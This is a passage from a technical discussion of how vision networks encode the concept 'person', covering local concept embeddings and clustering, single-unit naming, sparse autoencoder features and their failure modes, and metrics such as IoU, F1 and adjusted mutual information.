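This method can also flag a small, coherent group as outliers. Suppose 490 person vectors lie at one point and 10 lie at another, a distance d away. Each of the 10 has a total distance of 490d to the other vectors, compared with 10d for each of the 490, so the method would flag all 10. Someone looking for rare kinds of person image would need to check whether the outliers are close together before discarding them.

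### When an average fails and a single direction works

Cluster averages also show how the person vectors are arranged. For each network, the table gives the mean IoU on the 500 person masks in the layer that Mikriukov and colleagues clustered.

| Network | LoCE, on its own image | Best-matching cluster mean | Net2Vec | Global mean of the LoCEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
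| DETR | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| EfficientNet | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ViT | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| SWIN | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

In DETR, the score falls from 0.70 to 0.65 and then to 0.45 as each vector has to cover more photographs. Net2Vec uses a single direction for everyone and still reaches 0.63, only 0.02 below the cluster means, so the drop is weak evidence that the network represents people in several ways that no single direction can capture. Network Dissection, a baseline that uses only the best-matching channel, reaches just 0.20 in the same DETR block. The cluster means beat Net2Vec for people in 14 of the 17 layers compared, all except the last tested layers of DETR, ViT and SWIN.

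SWIN is the clearest counterexample. The global mean of its LoCEs scored 0.01, while a single direction trained on all the photographs together scored 0.57. This layer therefore has a direction that works reasonably well for "person", but averaging the local vectors did not produce it.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has three channels, for limbs, blue and white. One person wears blue and stands in front of snow, and another wears white and stands in front of the sea. Both backgrounds also activate the limb channel slightly:

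| Picture | Activations on the person | Activations on the background | Local vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue clothes, white snow | (1, 3, 0) | (0.2, 0, 3) | (1, 1, −1) |
| White clothes, blue sea | (1, 0, 3) | (0.2, 3, 0) | (1, −1, 1) |

Each local vector works on its own picture, giving the person a score of 4 and the background −2.8. Their average is (1, 0, 0), which gives the person 1 and the background 0.2. Both scores are above the cut-off of zero, so the average marks the entire picture as person. But the vector (1, −0.1, −0.1) works on both pictures, giving each person 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and each background 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Training on the two pictures together can find such a vector because it penalises the background score of 0.2, while averaging includes no check of the combined vector's scores.

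In this example, the average (1, 0, 0) would mark both people perfectly if the cut-off were 0.5 instead of 0, so its direction isn't bad. LoCEs have no constant term to move the cut-off, so a small shift in the scores can ruin the mask. In SWIN, the shift was probably downwards. Marking the whole picture would give an IoU equal to the share of the picture that people fill, which almost certainly averages more than 1 per cent. A score of 0.01 therefore suggests that the average marked almost nothing or marked the wrong places. Repeating the test with an adjustable cut-off would show whether the direction itself was the problem.

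So clusters don't prove that a single direction is inadequate. The vectors in the example are far apart and could easily fall into separate clusters, yet one direction works for both pictures. For the same reason, a large gap between Net2Vec and the global mean is weaker evidence that a concept is scattered. In SWIN's last layer, the gap for people is 0.56, but the retrieval score is 0.76, so most person vectors have other person vectors as their nearest neighbours.

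A follow-up study, *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025), found a gap in the opposite direction. It tested the same six networks and VGG16, an older classifier, on photographs from PASCAL VOC and ImageNet. In late layers, the averaged local vectors scored 0.48 and Net2Vec 0.45, and the averages were also slightly ahead in early and middle layers. These scores show that averaging often works, but they combine all concepts and networks, with standard deviations of about 0.25, so they don't show what happened to people in SWIN. Which method scores higher seems to depend on the data and training settings.

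Some of the scores also suggest that the local fits could be better. Mikriukov and colleagues treat a LoCE's score on its own image as the maximum that the averages could reach. But in EfficientNet, the cluster means scored 0.60 and the LoCEs 0.57, and in SWIN, Net2Vec scored 0.57 and the LoCEs 0.54. A vector fitted to one photograph should score at least as well on it as a vector fitted to many. The 50 training steps may not have reached the best fit, or the vector with the lowest loss may not be the one with the highest IoU. If the fits stopped early, some of the distance between two person vectors comes from the fitting rather than the network.

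### How much a vector changes

Schwalbe and colleagues tested how much the background affects a local vector (LoCE). They cut out the labelled objects and pasted them onto photographs of places, patchworks of such photographs, and artificially generated scenes. They fitted new vectors and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. LoCEs for the same concept and layer differed strongly between background types, much more than Net2Vec vectors did. Averaging the LoCEs removed most of the difference.

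This is direct evidence that a LoCE can change a lot while the object stays the same, and it supports the worry that the surfing cluster may be partly based on the sea in the images. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Schwalbe and colleagues didn't look for groups within "person", and the vectors could all change with the background while those for surfers remained closer to each other than to those for skiers.

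Averaged vectors for people were fairly insensitive to the background. Schwalbe and colleagues fitted vectors to ordinary photographs and tested them on people pasted into ten types of scene. Compared with the score on arbitrary backgrounds, the IoU ranged from 10.7 per cent lower in machinery rooms to 4.6 per cent higher near water. For trains, the range was from 30.8 per cent lower to 10.5 per cent higher. The averaged vector for "person" therefore seems to rely mostly on the people, even if the individual vectors vary with their backgrounds.

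Image noise affects some networks more than others. In Mikriukov and colleagues' noise test, the correlation at 10 per cent noise was 0.84 in ViT's last layer but only 0.47 in SWIN's. Even at 1 per cent noise, which is barely visible, SWIN's correlation was 0.79. Averaging also failed badly in SWIN's last layer, so its person clusters deserve the most caution.

TCAV's concept vectors also vary with random sampling, because the method usually uses randomly chosen pictures as counterexamples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved that under certain conditions the variance of such a vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, so using four times as many roughly halves the standard deviation. They also measured the variance over ten independent runs for the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50,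 an image classifier, and compared it with a curve of the form a/N + b.

A LoCE doesn't have this source of variation, because its fit starts from zero and uses the whole photograph. Fitting it again gives practically the same vector. But each fit uses only one background, so the vector isn't necessarily a stable description of the person. A second photograph of the same person on another beach could give a very different one.

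Wenkmann and Garreau show that averaging over s independent runs divides the variance by s. If the LoCEs in a cluster vary independently, the same reasoning applies to their mean, so the mean of 10 LoCEs has a standard deviation about 32 per cent as large as that of a single LoCE, and the mean of 250 has one about 6 per cent as large. Small clusters, such as those for individual sports, therefore have the least reliable averages.

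Wenkmann and Garreau also summarise two earlier findings. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) found that vectors for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when researchers fit them to different collections of pictures. The clusters from 500 COCO masks might therefore look different in another collection, but Mikriukov and colleagues describe the person clusters only for COCO. Nicolson and colleagues (2025) found that a concept's vector can depend on where in the picture the concept appears. If photographers tend to put surfers and tennis players in different parts of the frame, position could be another reason pictures of them fall into separate groups.

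*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) argues that concept representations must be stable before anyone uses them for safety-relevant purposes, and proposes a measure that combines separation with consistency. Mikriukov and colleagues don't report a stability measure for the person clusters.

### How to test the clusters

The simplest test is to leave out some of the photographs and cluster the rest again. A researcher could remove a random fifth of the 500 person vectors, repeat the clustering, and look for the new cluster that best matches each old one. The match between an old cluster A and a new cluster B, counting only photographs that were in both runs, is

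J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is calculated the same way as IoU, but with lists of photographs instead of pixels. Suppose 20 tennis photographs from the old cluster remain, and the best new cluster contains 18 of them plus 6 baseball photographs. The union has 26 photographs, so J is 18/26, or 0.69. After a hundred repetitions, a cluster that nearly always scores above 0.9 clearly doesn't depend on a few particular photographs, while one that often drops to 0.4 probably does. The researcher would have to fix the cutting rule in advance, because choosing a new height by hand each time could make the clusters look more stable than they are.

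Mikriukov and colleagues resampled their data 50 times, but only when clustering all the categories together. They measured purity, the share of vectors that carry the most common label in their cluster. In DETR's second block it was 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The overall degree of mixing was therefore stable, but different groupings of photographs can have the same purity.

They also point to the stable number of clusters, which averaged between 17 and 21 for every COCO layer tested. The automatic cutting rule probably explains most of this stability, because it leaves small branches undivided. MobileNetV3's middle layer had 17.4 clusters with a purity of only 0.26, while DETR's second block had 17.8 with a purity of 0.48. Since such different arrangements give nearly the same number of clusters, the number is weak evidence of how a layer arranges the images.

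Changing the random seed tests whether the results are repeatable. Ward's method involves no random choices, so a new seed leaves its tree unchanged, but UMAP and the Gaussian mixture model usually start from random choices. If surfers form their own oval in nearly every run, the plot is at least repeatable. A group that appears in only a third of the runs is too unstable to name.

A repeatable group can still be an artefact, because an algorithm may divide a smooth range at the same place every time. Testing for this requires null data, meaning artificial vectors that resemble the real ones but contain no groups. Shuffling each channel's weights among the 500 person vectors keeps the values in each channel but removes the correlations between channels. This is too weak a test, because any correlation in the real data would make it look different, even if it contained no groups. A stricter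 test draws 500 vectors from a single Gaussian cloud with the same mean and correlations as the real ones. This cloud can be long and narrow, as the real data might be if people varied smoothly in distance, but it has no gaps.

The researcher would then run the whole procedure on, say, 99 artificial collections, including the UMAP step, since UMAP may create some of the apparent groups. If BIC typically selects six ovals for the artificial collections as well as for the real data, the six ovals aren't evidence of six kinds of person. If the gap between clusters is wider in the real data than in all 99 artificial collections, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100.

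Mikriukov and colleagues write that UMAP preserves local density, but they acknowledge that reducing the number of dimensions distorts information. They don't measure how much it distorts the LoCEs. Some distortion is unavoidable, because up to 257 points can all be the same distance from one another in a space with 256 axes, but only three can on a flat plot. If ten kinds of person were equally far apart in a network's space, the plot would have to show some of them as closer than others.

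UMAP is especially likely to distort small groups. It links each vector to its nearest neighbours, and the user sets how many it considers. If the setting is 15 and there are only 12 images of surfers, each has 11 others to link to, so at least four of its neighbours must show something else. These links tend to pull the surfers towards other groups on the plot, even if the surfers are well separated in the full space. A researcher can check for distortion by listing each vector's ten nearest neighbours in the full space and on the plot, and counting how many appear in both lists.

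Clustering without UMAP avoids the problem. Ward's method already does this, and Mikriukov and colleagues suggest trying the Gaussian mixture model on the full vectors too. But in 256 dimensions, a cloud of unrestricted shape has 256 numbers for its centre, 32,896 for its shape and one for its share of the points. 500 vectors are far too few to estimate over 33,000 numbers per cloud. Ignoring the correlations between channels reduces this to 513 per cloud, which is still more than the number of vectors. It is more practical to reduce the vectors first with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest PCA as a simpler way to model how LoCEs are distributed. PCA also loses information, but it doesn't stretch some neighbourhoods and squeeze others as UMAP does.

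It is also unknown whether newer networks produce the same groups. Schwalbe and colleagues used the original six networks and VGG16, and note that later versions of YOLO and DETR still need checking. Paulke and colleagues used street scenes, where few people are likely to be surfing, skiing or playing tennis. Neither study replicates the sports clusters on a backbone from 2025 or 2026.

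## Evidence from single units and sparse features

Clustering LoCEs puts each photograph into exactly one group. A photograph of a surfer in a wetsuit at sunset must go with the surfers, the wetsuits or the sunsets, even if the network represents all three. Researchers can instead start from a single unit, meaning one channel of a convolutional layer or one entry of a vector, and find which pictures activate it. Many units can be active on the same photograph, so this approach can describe a photograph in several ways.

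### Naming a unit from labelled masks

Bau, Zhou and colleagues published Network Dissection, the best-known method for naming units, in 2017. It runs a network on the BRODEN pictures and sets a threshold for each unit that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceed. It then enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the picture, marks every position above the threshold, and measures the intersection over union (IoU) between the marked positions and the masks for each labelled concept across the whole collection. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's name if that IoU passes a low cut-off, 0.04 in the original work. Net2Vec later reused the 0.5 per cent threshold rule.

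BRODEN labels people and body parts, so a unit can be named "person" or "head". It has no labels for activities. A unit that responded only to surfers would be named "person" or "sea", depending on which masks it overlapped more, and the name would not show that the unit distinguishes surfers from other people.

The threshold also limits the score for any concept that fills a large share of the pixels. Suppose people fill 5 per cent of all the pixels in a collection. A unit that is above its threshold at 0.5 per cent of positions can cover at most a tenth of that area, so its IoU can't exceed 0.1 even if it marks only people. A low score could therefore come from a unit that marks a few people completely or from one that marks a small part of every person.

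In Mikriukov and colleagues' comparison, the best single channel for people in DETR's second encoder block would easily pass the original cut-off, but its IoU was less than a third of that for a weighted sum of all the channels. Most of this layer's information about where people are must therefore be spread over other channels.

### One unit, several kinds of picture

Naming a unit also hides the variety in the pictures that activate it. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) grouped the pictures that activate units in a variant of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, then synthesised an image for each group.

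Each unit in the last layer scores one ImageNet category, and for each of these units they collected the roughly 1,300 training pictures of its category. For a unit in a hidden layer, they collected the 1,000 pictures out of 50,000 that activated it most. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers, which was 4,096 long in the deep layer they used for the category units. PCA reduced the list to 50 numbers, and t-SNE, a plotting method similar to UMAP, reduced those to two. K-means, an algorithm that divides points among a chosen number of centres, then split the plotted points into ten groups.

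For each group, they averaged the 15 pictures nearest the centre. The result is a blur that keeps little more than the layout and colours. Starting from this blur, they adjusted the pixels step by step to find an image x that maximises

(activation of the unit on x) − R(x)

where R is a penalty on images that don't look natural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too much. Earlier methods started from random noise and tended to mix colours and fragments from different kinds of picture.

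Some of the groups differed in whether they contained people. For the "bow tie" unit, Nguyen and colleagues found ties against a white background, one person wearing a tie, two people wearing ties, and cats wearing ties. The "fishing reel" groups included close-ups of reels, reels beside fish, and people fishing at sea. People can thus appear in many of the pictures that activate a unit labeled with an object, and they may help to activate it.

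The clearest example of a unit that may respond to surroundings is in a hidden layer. The unit's synthetic image looked like a mixture of a scuba diver and a turtle, and the 15 pictures that activated it most included divers, turtles, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest calling it a "something underwater" unit. Scuba diver is one of the three ImageNet categories that name a kind of person, so this unit seems to group a person with sea animals rather than with people on land. Someone who saw only the diver pictures could easily have called it a diver unit.

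But Nguyen and colleagues weren't sure that the unit represents a single idea. It might combine several unrelated detectors, or the number of groups they chose, ten, might have been too small to separate the turtles from the divers. They tried two methods that trace an activation back to the pixels, and neither settled the question.

The synthesis can also fail. It turned a starting image of a stuffed pepper into a whole pepper, and for one hidden unit it turned starting images of a photocopier and a truck both into a yellow dog. The groups are based on the activations of the whole layer, but the unit has only one activation, so a group may reflect a distinction in the layer that doesn't affect the unit.

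O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) took the pictures that most activate a unit, grouped them by the activations of the whole layer, and derived a separate concept vector from each group. A unit that responds to unrelated things then yields several vectors, each with a narrower meaning. Like the LoCE clusters, these groups depend on distances between whole vectors, but the pictures being grouped all strongly activate the same unit.

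CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, has units that group people by who they are. Goh and colleagues (2021) reported units for particular public figures and for emotions. One unit responded to a person in a Spider-Man costume, to drawings of the character and to the written word "spider". Captions link these pictures by naming the character, even though the pictures share no pose or background. A detector trained to label everyone "person" gets no comparable training signal to develop such a unit.

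Researchers now rarely treat single units as the basic parts of a representation. A common explanation for mixed units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. If so, the directions for divers and turtles could both include the "underwater" unit, and examining units one at a time would never separate them.

### Rewriting a vector as a sum of features

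A sparse autoencoder looks for those directions without labels. It takes an activation vector x from a network, converts it into a longer list a that is mostly zeros, and reconstructs x from that list. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the usual form as

a = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

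ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and the b terms are learned constants. Each entry of a belongs to one feature. The matching row of W_enc determines when the feature is active, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. Together, these directions form the dictionary.

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d)

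where d is the number of features. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so λ controls how sparse the list is. Another version, called Top-K, drops the second term and keeps only the k highest entries for each input. The network under study stays fixed throughout.

Suppose a dictionary had features for a crouching body, a wetsuit, the sea and a tennis court. Two photographs might come out as

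surfer ≈ 1.3 × crouching + 0.8 × wetsuit + 1.1 × sea

tennis player ≈ 1.2 × crouching + 0.9 × court

The dictionary separates these pictures, as a clustering algorithm probably would, but it also records what they have in common. If DETR had a feature for an athletic pose, that could explain why a baseball photograph had skiers among its nearest neighbours.

Separate features also need fewer examples. If a set of 500 photographs includes every combination of four poses, four outfits and four settings, distinguishing them all takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 clusters, with fewer than eight photographs each on average. A dictionary needs only 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 features, and each can learn from about 125 photographs. A rare combination, such as someone in a business suit crouching on a beach, doesn't need its own cluster.

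The advantage disappears if the cues always occur together. If everyone who crouches in a wetsuit is also at sea, one feature for the combination reconstructs the pictures as well as three separate features would, and uses fewer features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this merging, called feature composition, among the method's known failures. A dictionary trained on ordinary photographs of surfers therefore has the same problem as the clusters.

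### How a person feature can split or go silent

A dictionary's size affects which kinds of people its features distinguish. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines feature splitting as one direction breaking up into several as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary might have one feature for people, while a larger one has separate features for skiers, surfers and people at tables. The network is the same in both cases, so we can't infer how many kinds of person it represents from the number of person features alone.

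Feature splitting does harm when the general feature stops activating on images that a narrow feature covers, which is called feature absorption. The sparsity penalty alone can cause this. Let p and s be perpendicular unit vectors for "person" and "skiing", and let a skier's vector be p + s. With one feature for each direction, both have activation 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A single feature in the direction (p + s)/√2 reconstructs the same vector with activation √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

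For this to work, the "person" feature has to be active on a plain person, whose vector is p, and silent on a skier. An encoder row equal to p − s does it:

(p − s) · p = 1

(p − s) · (p + s) = 1 − 1 = 0

The feature now fails to activate on skiers, even though they are people. A researcher who looked at the images that activate it most would see many kinds of people, label it "person", and not notice that skiers are missing.

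Zhang and colleagues measured absorption in the language model Gemma-2-2B, where the right answer is easy to check. One feature responded roughly to the letter "s" near the start of a token (a piece of text). It did not respond to 682 tokens that start with "s", and a feature for the fragment "st" covered 306 of these. But the "st" feature was also active on "estanding", which doesn't start with "s". Across the absorbing features, about half of the tokens that activated them didn't start with the letter in question.

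So the narrow feature isn't necessarily a subset of the broad one. In a vision model, the feature that is active on skiers in place of "person" might also be active on a rack of skis with nobody near it. It would then combine a kind of person with a kind of equipment, so it wouldn't be a subcategory of "person". Whether vision dictionaries do this with people would have to be tested on images, because results on letters can't settle it.

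Absorption also depends on how many features can be active at once. In Gemma, the probability that the broad feature was active when the narrow one was active rose from 0.41 to 0.99 as the autoencoders became less sparse. In the least sparse autoencoders, features respond to so many things that they become hard to name.

Researchers have redesigned autoencoders to keep both broad and narrow features. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries, so the first block of features has to reconstruct the vector on its own, the first two blocks have to reconstruct it together, and so on. This should preserve a general "person" feature in the first block, because the narrow features that could replace it aren't available there. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding* found that features resembled others in their own block more than those in other blocks. That would be expected if later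 features added only what was missing, such as skis, but also if the blocks had learned unrelated things.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, changed how the autoencoder chooses features. A standard encoder computes all the activations in one step, which causes errors when two directions are similar. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the direction (1, 0) for "person" and (0.8, 0.6) for "skier". For the input (0.8, 0.6), the encoder gives "person" an activation of 0.8 and "skier" an activation of 1. Multiplying each direction by its activation and adding the results gives (1.6, 0.6), which counts the person twice. Standard autoencoders avoid this by learning nearly perpendicular directions, so they tend not to keep both "person" and "person skiing".

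Costa and colleagues' version uses matching pursuit, which picks the feature direction that best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution, and then fits the next feature to the remainder. For the input (1, 0.3), "person" scores 1 and "skier" scores 0.98, so the method picks "person" first. This leaves a remainder of (0, 0.3), on which "skier" has an activation of 0.18.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the features chosen first looked like whole digits and the later ones like individual pen strokes. The same coarse-to-fine order would be desirable for people and their activities, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. Matching pursuit can keep both a broad feature and a narrow one, but the broad one isn't chosen when the narrow one fits the picture perfectly. With the input (0.8, 0.6), for example, "skier" scores 1 and leaves no remainder, so "person" is never chosen.

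### Is there a general person feature?

To find out how a dictionary represents a label, Klotz and colleagues compared its features with the object labels in MS COCO. They trained autoencoders on vectors from CLIP and from DINOv2, a self-supervised network, using one vector for each whole picture. The dictionaries had between 128 and 4,096 features. They counted a feature as "on" if its activation was above zero, and scored its agreement with a label by

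F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of pictures activating the feature that have the label, and recall is the share of pictures with the label that activate the feature.

The F₁ score of the best single feature drops when a concept splits across several features. For example, a set of 1,000 photographs might include 500 with people. A general feature that is on for 450 of those 500 and for 50 others has a precision and a recall of 0.9, so its F₁ is also 0.9. If a larger dictionary replaces it with narrow features, and the biggest of them is on for 150 photographs, all with people, that feature has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.3, and F₁ falls to 0.46. If three such features together cover 400 of the photographs with people, predicting a person whenever any of the three is on brings F₁ back up to 0.89.

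Klotz and colleagues built small sets of features by adding one at a time as long as the score improved. Sets of up to three matched the COCO labels better than single features in all four types of autoencoder they tested. An extra feature can improve the match by chance, especially when there are thousands to choose from, so they subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. The advantage remained, which suggests that many object labels correspond to several features.

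This makes it likely that "person" does too, but the averages can't confirm it because they combine all 80 COCO categories. "Person" is also an unusually common label. If half the photographs contain people, a feature that is on for every picture gets an F₁ of 0.67 without distinguishing anything. Deciding whether a general person feature exists would require the scores for "person" alone at each dictionary size and a list of the kinds of people each feature misses.

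In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show CLIP features for human faces and frowning faces, and mention another for a knight in armour. The face feature is fairly general, but it would miss people who are facing away or too distant for their faces to be visible.

How specific the features are also changes during training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs and fitted autoencoders to its layers at many points during training. They called a feature class-specific if its activation for the second-strongest ImageNet category was less than half its activation for the strongest.

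| Training epoch | Active features | Specific to one category | Specific to a family of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 (8%) | 0 |
| 100 | 959 | 259 (27%) | 22 |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 (31%) | 35 |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 (33%) | 42 |

Each autoencoder had 960 features, so the later totals must combine more than one layer. The share of class-specific features roughly quadrupled over the whole run, mostly in the first 100 epochs. These features could include one for scuba divers or baseball players, but not a general person feature, because people appear in pictures from so many ImageNet categories. A general person feature would be among the 903 remaining features at epoch 300, and ImageNet's labels can't be used to identify it.

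Järve and colleagues point out that 960 features can't provide one for each of 1,000 categories, so the dictionary's size may partly explain why the features are so broad. They also found that the layer in which a feature is easiest to detect can change during training. These shifts happened mostly early in training and mostly towards earlier layers, by about 2.5 layers on average where the shift was strongest. A search in a single layer could therefore miss a person feature that is easier to find in another. These results come from one small network trained with labels, and Järve and colleagues leave self-supervised training and other random seeds to future work.

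### Combining features to pick out a subcategory

Klotz and colleagues built sets of features joined by "or", which suits a broad concept that has split into narrow ones. A subcategory may need "and" instead. For example, a "person" feature and a "snow" feature are each active for many pictures without skiers, but the pictures that activate both should include most pictures of skiers.

Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of this second kind on ten ImageNet categories, using vectors from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. For the tench, a fish, requiring five features to be on at once raised F₁ from 0.446 to 0.768 in one autoencoder. Each added feature can remove right pictures as well as wrong ones, so the score eventually falls if too many features are required.

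They also proved that a combination of features can pick out the surfers exactly only if no other picture lies in the smallest convex region that contains all of them. With a ReLU encoder, a feature is on for every vector on one side of a flat boundary. The region where several features are all on is therefore convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If a picture of someone paddling a canoe lies halfway between two pictures of surfers, every combination that includes both surfers also includes the canoeist.

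No increase in dictionary size can remove this limitation. A missing surfer feature might therefore mean that surfers don't occupy a region of their own, even if the layer contains much information about surfing. Top-K features can have regions of other shapes, because whether one feature is on depends on how strong the others are. Zhang and colleagues tested ten image categories and the five possible star ratings of Yelp reviews, and 12 of these 15 concepts got their best score from a single Top-K feature. Even a feature that matches a concept well in such an autoencoder may therefore depend on many others that a researcher never looks at.

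### What the most active pictures can hide

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. When those pictures all show surfers and the sea, the feature could be responding to either. The neighbours of the surfboard photograph are ambiguous in the same way.

The monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues introduced for CLIP features, puts a number on how alike a feature's pictures are. It averages the similarity of pairs of pictures and gives the most weight to pairs that activate the feature strongly. In simplified form,

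score = Σ aᵢaⱼ s(i, j) / Σ aᵢaⱼ, summed over all pairs of pictures

where aᵢ is the feature's activation on picture i, and s(i, j) is the similarity of the two pictures according to an image encoder. A feature for surfers and a feature for the sea could both be active on the same surfing photographs and get nearly the same high score. The score measures whether the pictures belong together, and it leaves open what the feature responds to in them.

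The score may not even show that the autoencoder has learned anything. Klotz and colleagues computed it for trained autoencoders, for an untrained one with random weights, and for random activations, and the average changed little. Another measure, which checks whether pictures keep the same neighbours after encoding, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. This is probably partly because CLIP already gives similar pictures similar vectors, so the pictures furthest along even a random direction will tend to be similar, and could all show surfers.

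This control randomises the autoencoder but keeps the trained vision network. Randomising the vision network instead would test whether the groups come from training at all, since even an untrained network might group photographs of the sea by their similar colours. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a control of this kind on language models, and the same could be true of vision networks. If an untrained network also gave a feature whose top pictures were surfers, such a feature in the trained network would be poor evidence that training had produced a category for them.

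Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test of feature names in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided pictures into patches and had a model caption each patch. They then gave a language model the captions and activations for five pictures that strongly activated a feature, and it proposed what the feature responds to. A language model then used that explanation to predict the activation of every patch in five other strongly activating pictures and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

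This test could separate "surfer" from "sea" in some cases. If the explanation is "surfer" but the feature is active all over the water, the predictions will be wrong for most patches. In a user study, the test's score agreed with human judgement, but Chiaburu and colleagues found that the standard measures, including the monosemanticity score, did not correlate with it or with one another. Their image collections mostly show one object per picture, so crowded scenes with people might give different results.

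Even a good match between an explanation and the active patches can mislead, because a transformer mixes information from the whole image. Han and colleagues describe a CLIP feature they call "despair" that was most active on a patch of background floor, which seems to have contributed little. The patches that produced the activation showed spilled pills, and the feature responded only when a frowning face was also present.

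Han and colleagues scored each patch's contribution to a feature's activation by tracing the activation backwards through the autoencoder and the transformer. To check the scores, they started from a blank image, added patches of the original in order of score, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. It returned faster than when they added the patches with the highest activation first. The gain was only modest for features whose activation was already concentrated on what they seemed to represent.

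Han and colleagues also examined the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before the ninth layer, they found few that activated in a different place from what caused them to activate. By layer 22, about 14 of the 100 did. But they used a Matryoshka autoencoder, so the first 100 features probably come from the broadest block and don't represent the whole dictionary. The deeper features of this kind, including the knight in armour, tended to be abstract or to combine several things. Even if such a feature activates exactly over the person, its cue may not be person-bound.

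Klotz and colleagues approached causes from the other direction, by removing things from pictures. They used an image generator to erase one kind of object from a COCO photograph and keep the rest of the scene. Of the 9,000 edited pairs, 2,534 survived the checks. Human reviewers rejected 36 per cent of the pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there. For each label, the score is

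(share of pairs in which its features switch off) − (share in which they switch on)

where a set counts as on if any of its features is on. In trained autoencoders, the average was clearly positive, while in the untrained one it was close to zero. It also revealed a cost of large dictionaries. For three of the four types of autoencoder, the match with the labels kept improving or levelled off as the dictionary grew, but the response to removing the object got worse, in most cases beyond about 1,000 features.

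Narrow features that depend on the surroundings could cause this pattern. For example, the set for "person" might include a feature for surfing scenes. This feature would improve the match on ordinary photographs, because nearly every surfing scene contains a surfer. But if the generator erased the surfer and left the board and the waves, the feature would stay on, so the whole set would still count as on. Klotz and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their edited pictures could be used to test it. "Person" is the most common category in those pictures, and when a photograph shows one surfer and one surfboard, their rule removes whichever is larger.

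An insertion test would complement this by showing the network the surfer's patches alone, then the sea's alone, and then both. If the surfer's patches activate the feature and the sea's do not, the feature responds to something on the person. If the feature needs both, as with the face and the pills, it doesn't fit either category, person-bound or surrounding. However, an inactive feature would be harder to interpret than an active one, because a cut-out surfer on a blank picture is unlike anything the network saw in training.

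## Measuring which cues are encoded with labels for pose, activity, clothing and scene

Someone who looks at a cluster of surfers and concludes that the network grouped them by pose is guessing. Testing that guess requires pose labels for each person, made without looking at the clusters, and a measure of how well the labels and clusters agree. MS COCO already has some suitable labels. It marks up to 17 body points, such as knees and shoulders, for many of its people, and every picture has captions. Researchers could use these to check the cluster names for the 500 person vectors of Mikriukov and colleagues.

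Other labels require paid annotation. For *StreetStyle*, Matzen, Bala and Snavely (2017) paid online workers about $4,000 to label the clothing in some 27,000 pictures of people. Five workers answered each question, and an answer counted if at least three agreed. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone is wearing a hat, at least three always agree unless some workers reject the picture as faulty, so the rule mostly filters questions with more possible answers, such as the pattern on a shirt.

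### Scoring how well clusters match labels

Mutual information measures how much knowing a picture's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its label:

I(U; V) = Σ p(u, v) log₂ [ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ]

Here p(u, v) is the share of pictures that are in cluster u and have label v, p(u) is the share in cluster u, and p(v) is the share with label v. If half the people in a collection are crouching and half are standing, the uncertainty about pose is 1 bit. Clusters that separate the two poses perfectly score 1, and clusters unrelated to pose score 0.

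Small clusters inflate this score. Splitting 500 such pictures at random into five equal clusters gives an average of about 0.006 bits of mutual information with pose. Splitting them into 50 clusters of ten gives an average of about 0.075 bits, because a group of ten often has six or seven crouching people by chance. Giving every picture its own cluster produces the full 1 bit, even though such clusters don't group pictures by pose.

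Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this by subtracting the score expected from chance:

AMI = ( I − E[I] ) / ( ½[H(U) + H(V)] − E[I] )

E[I] is the average mutual information over random groupings with the same cluster sizes and label counts, and H is the uncertainty in the clusters or the labels. AMI is 1 when the two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

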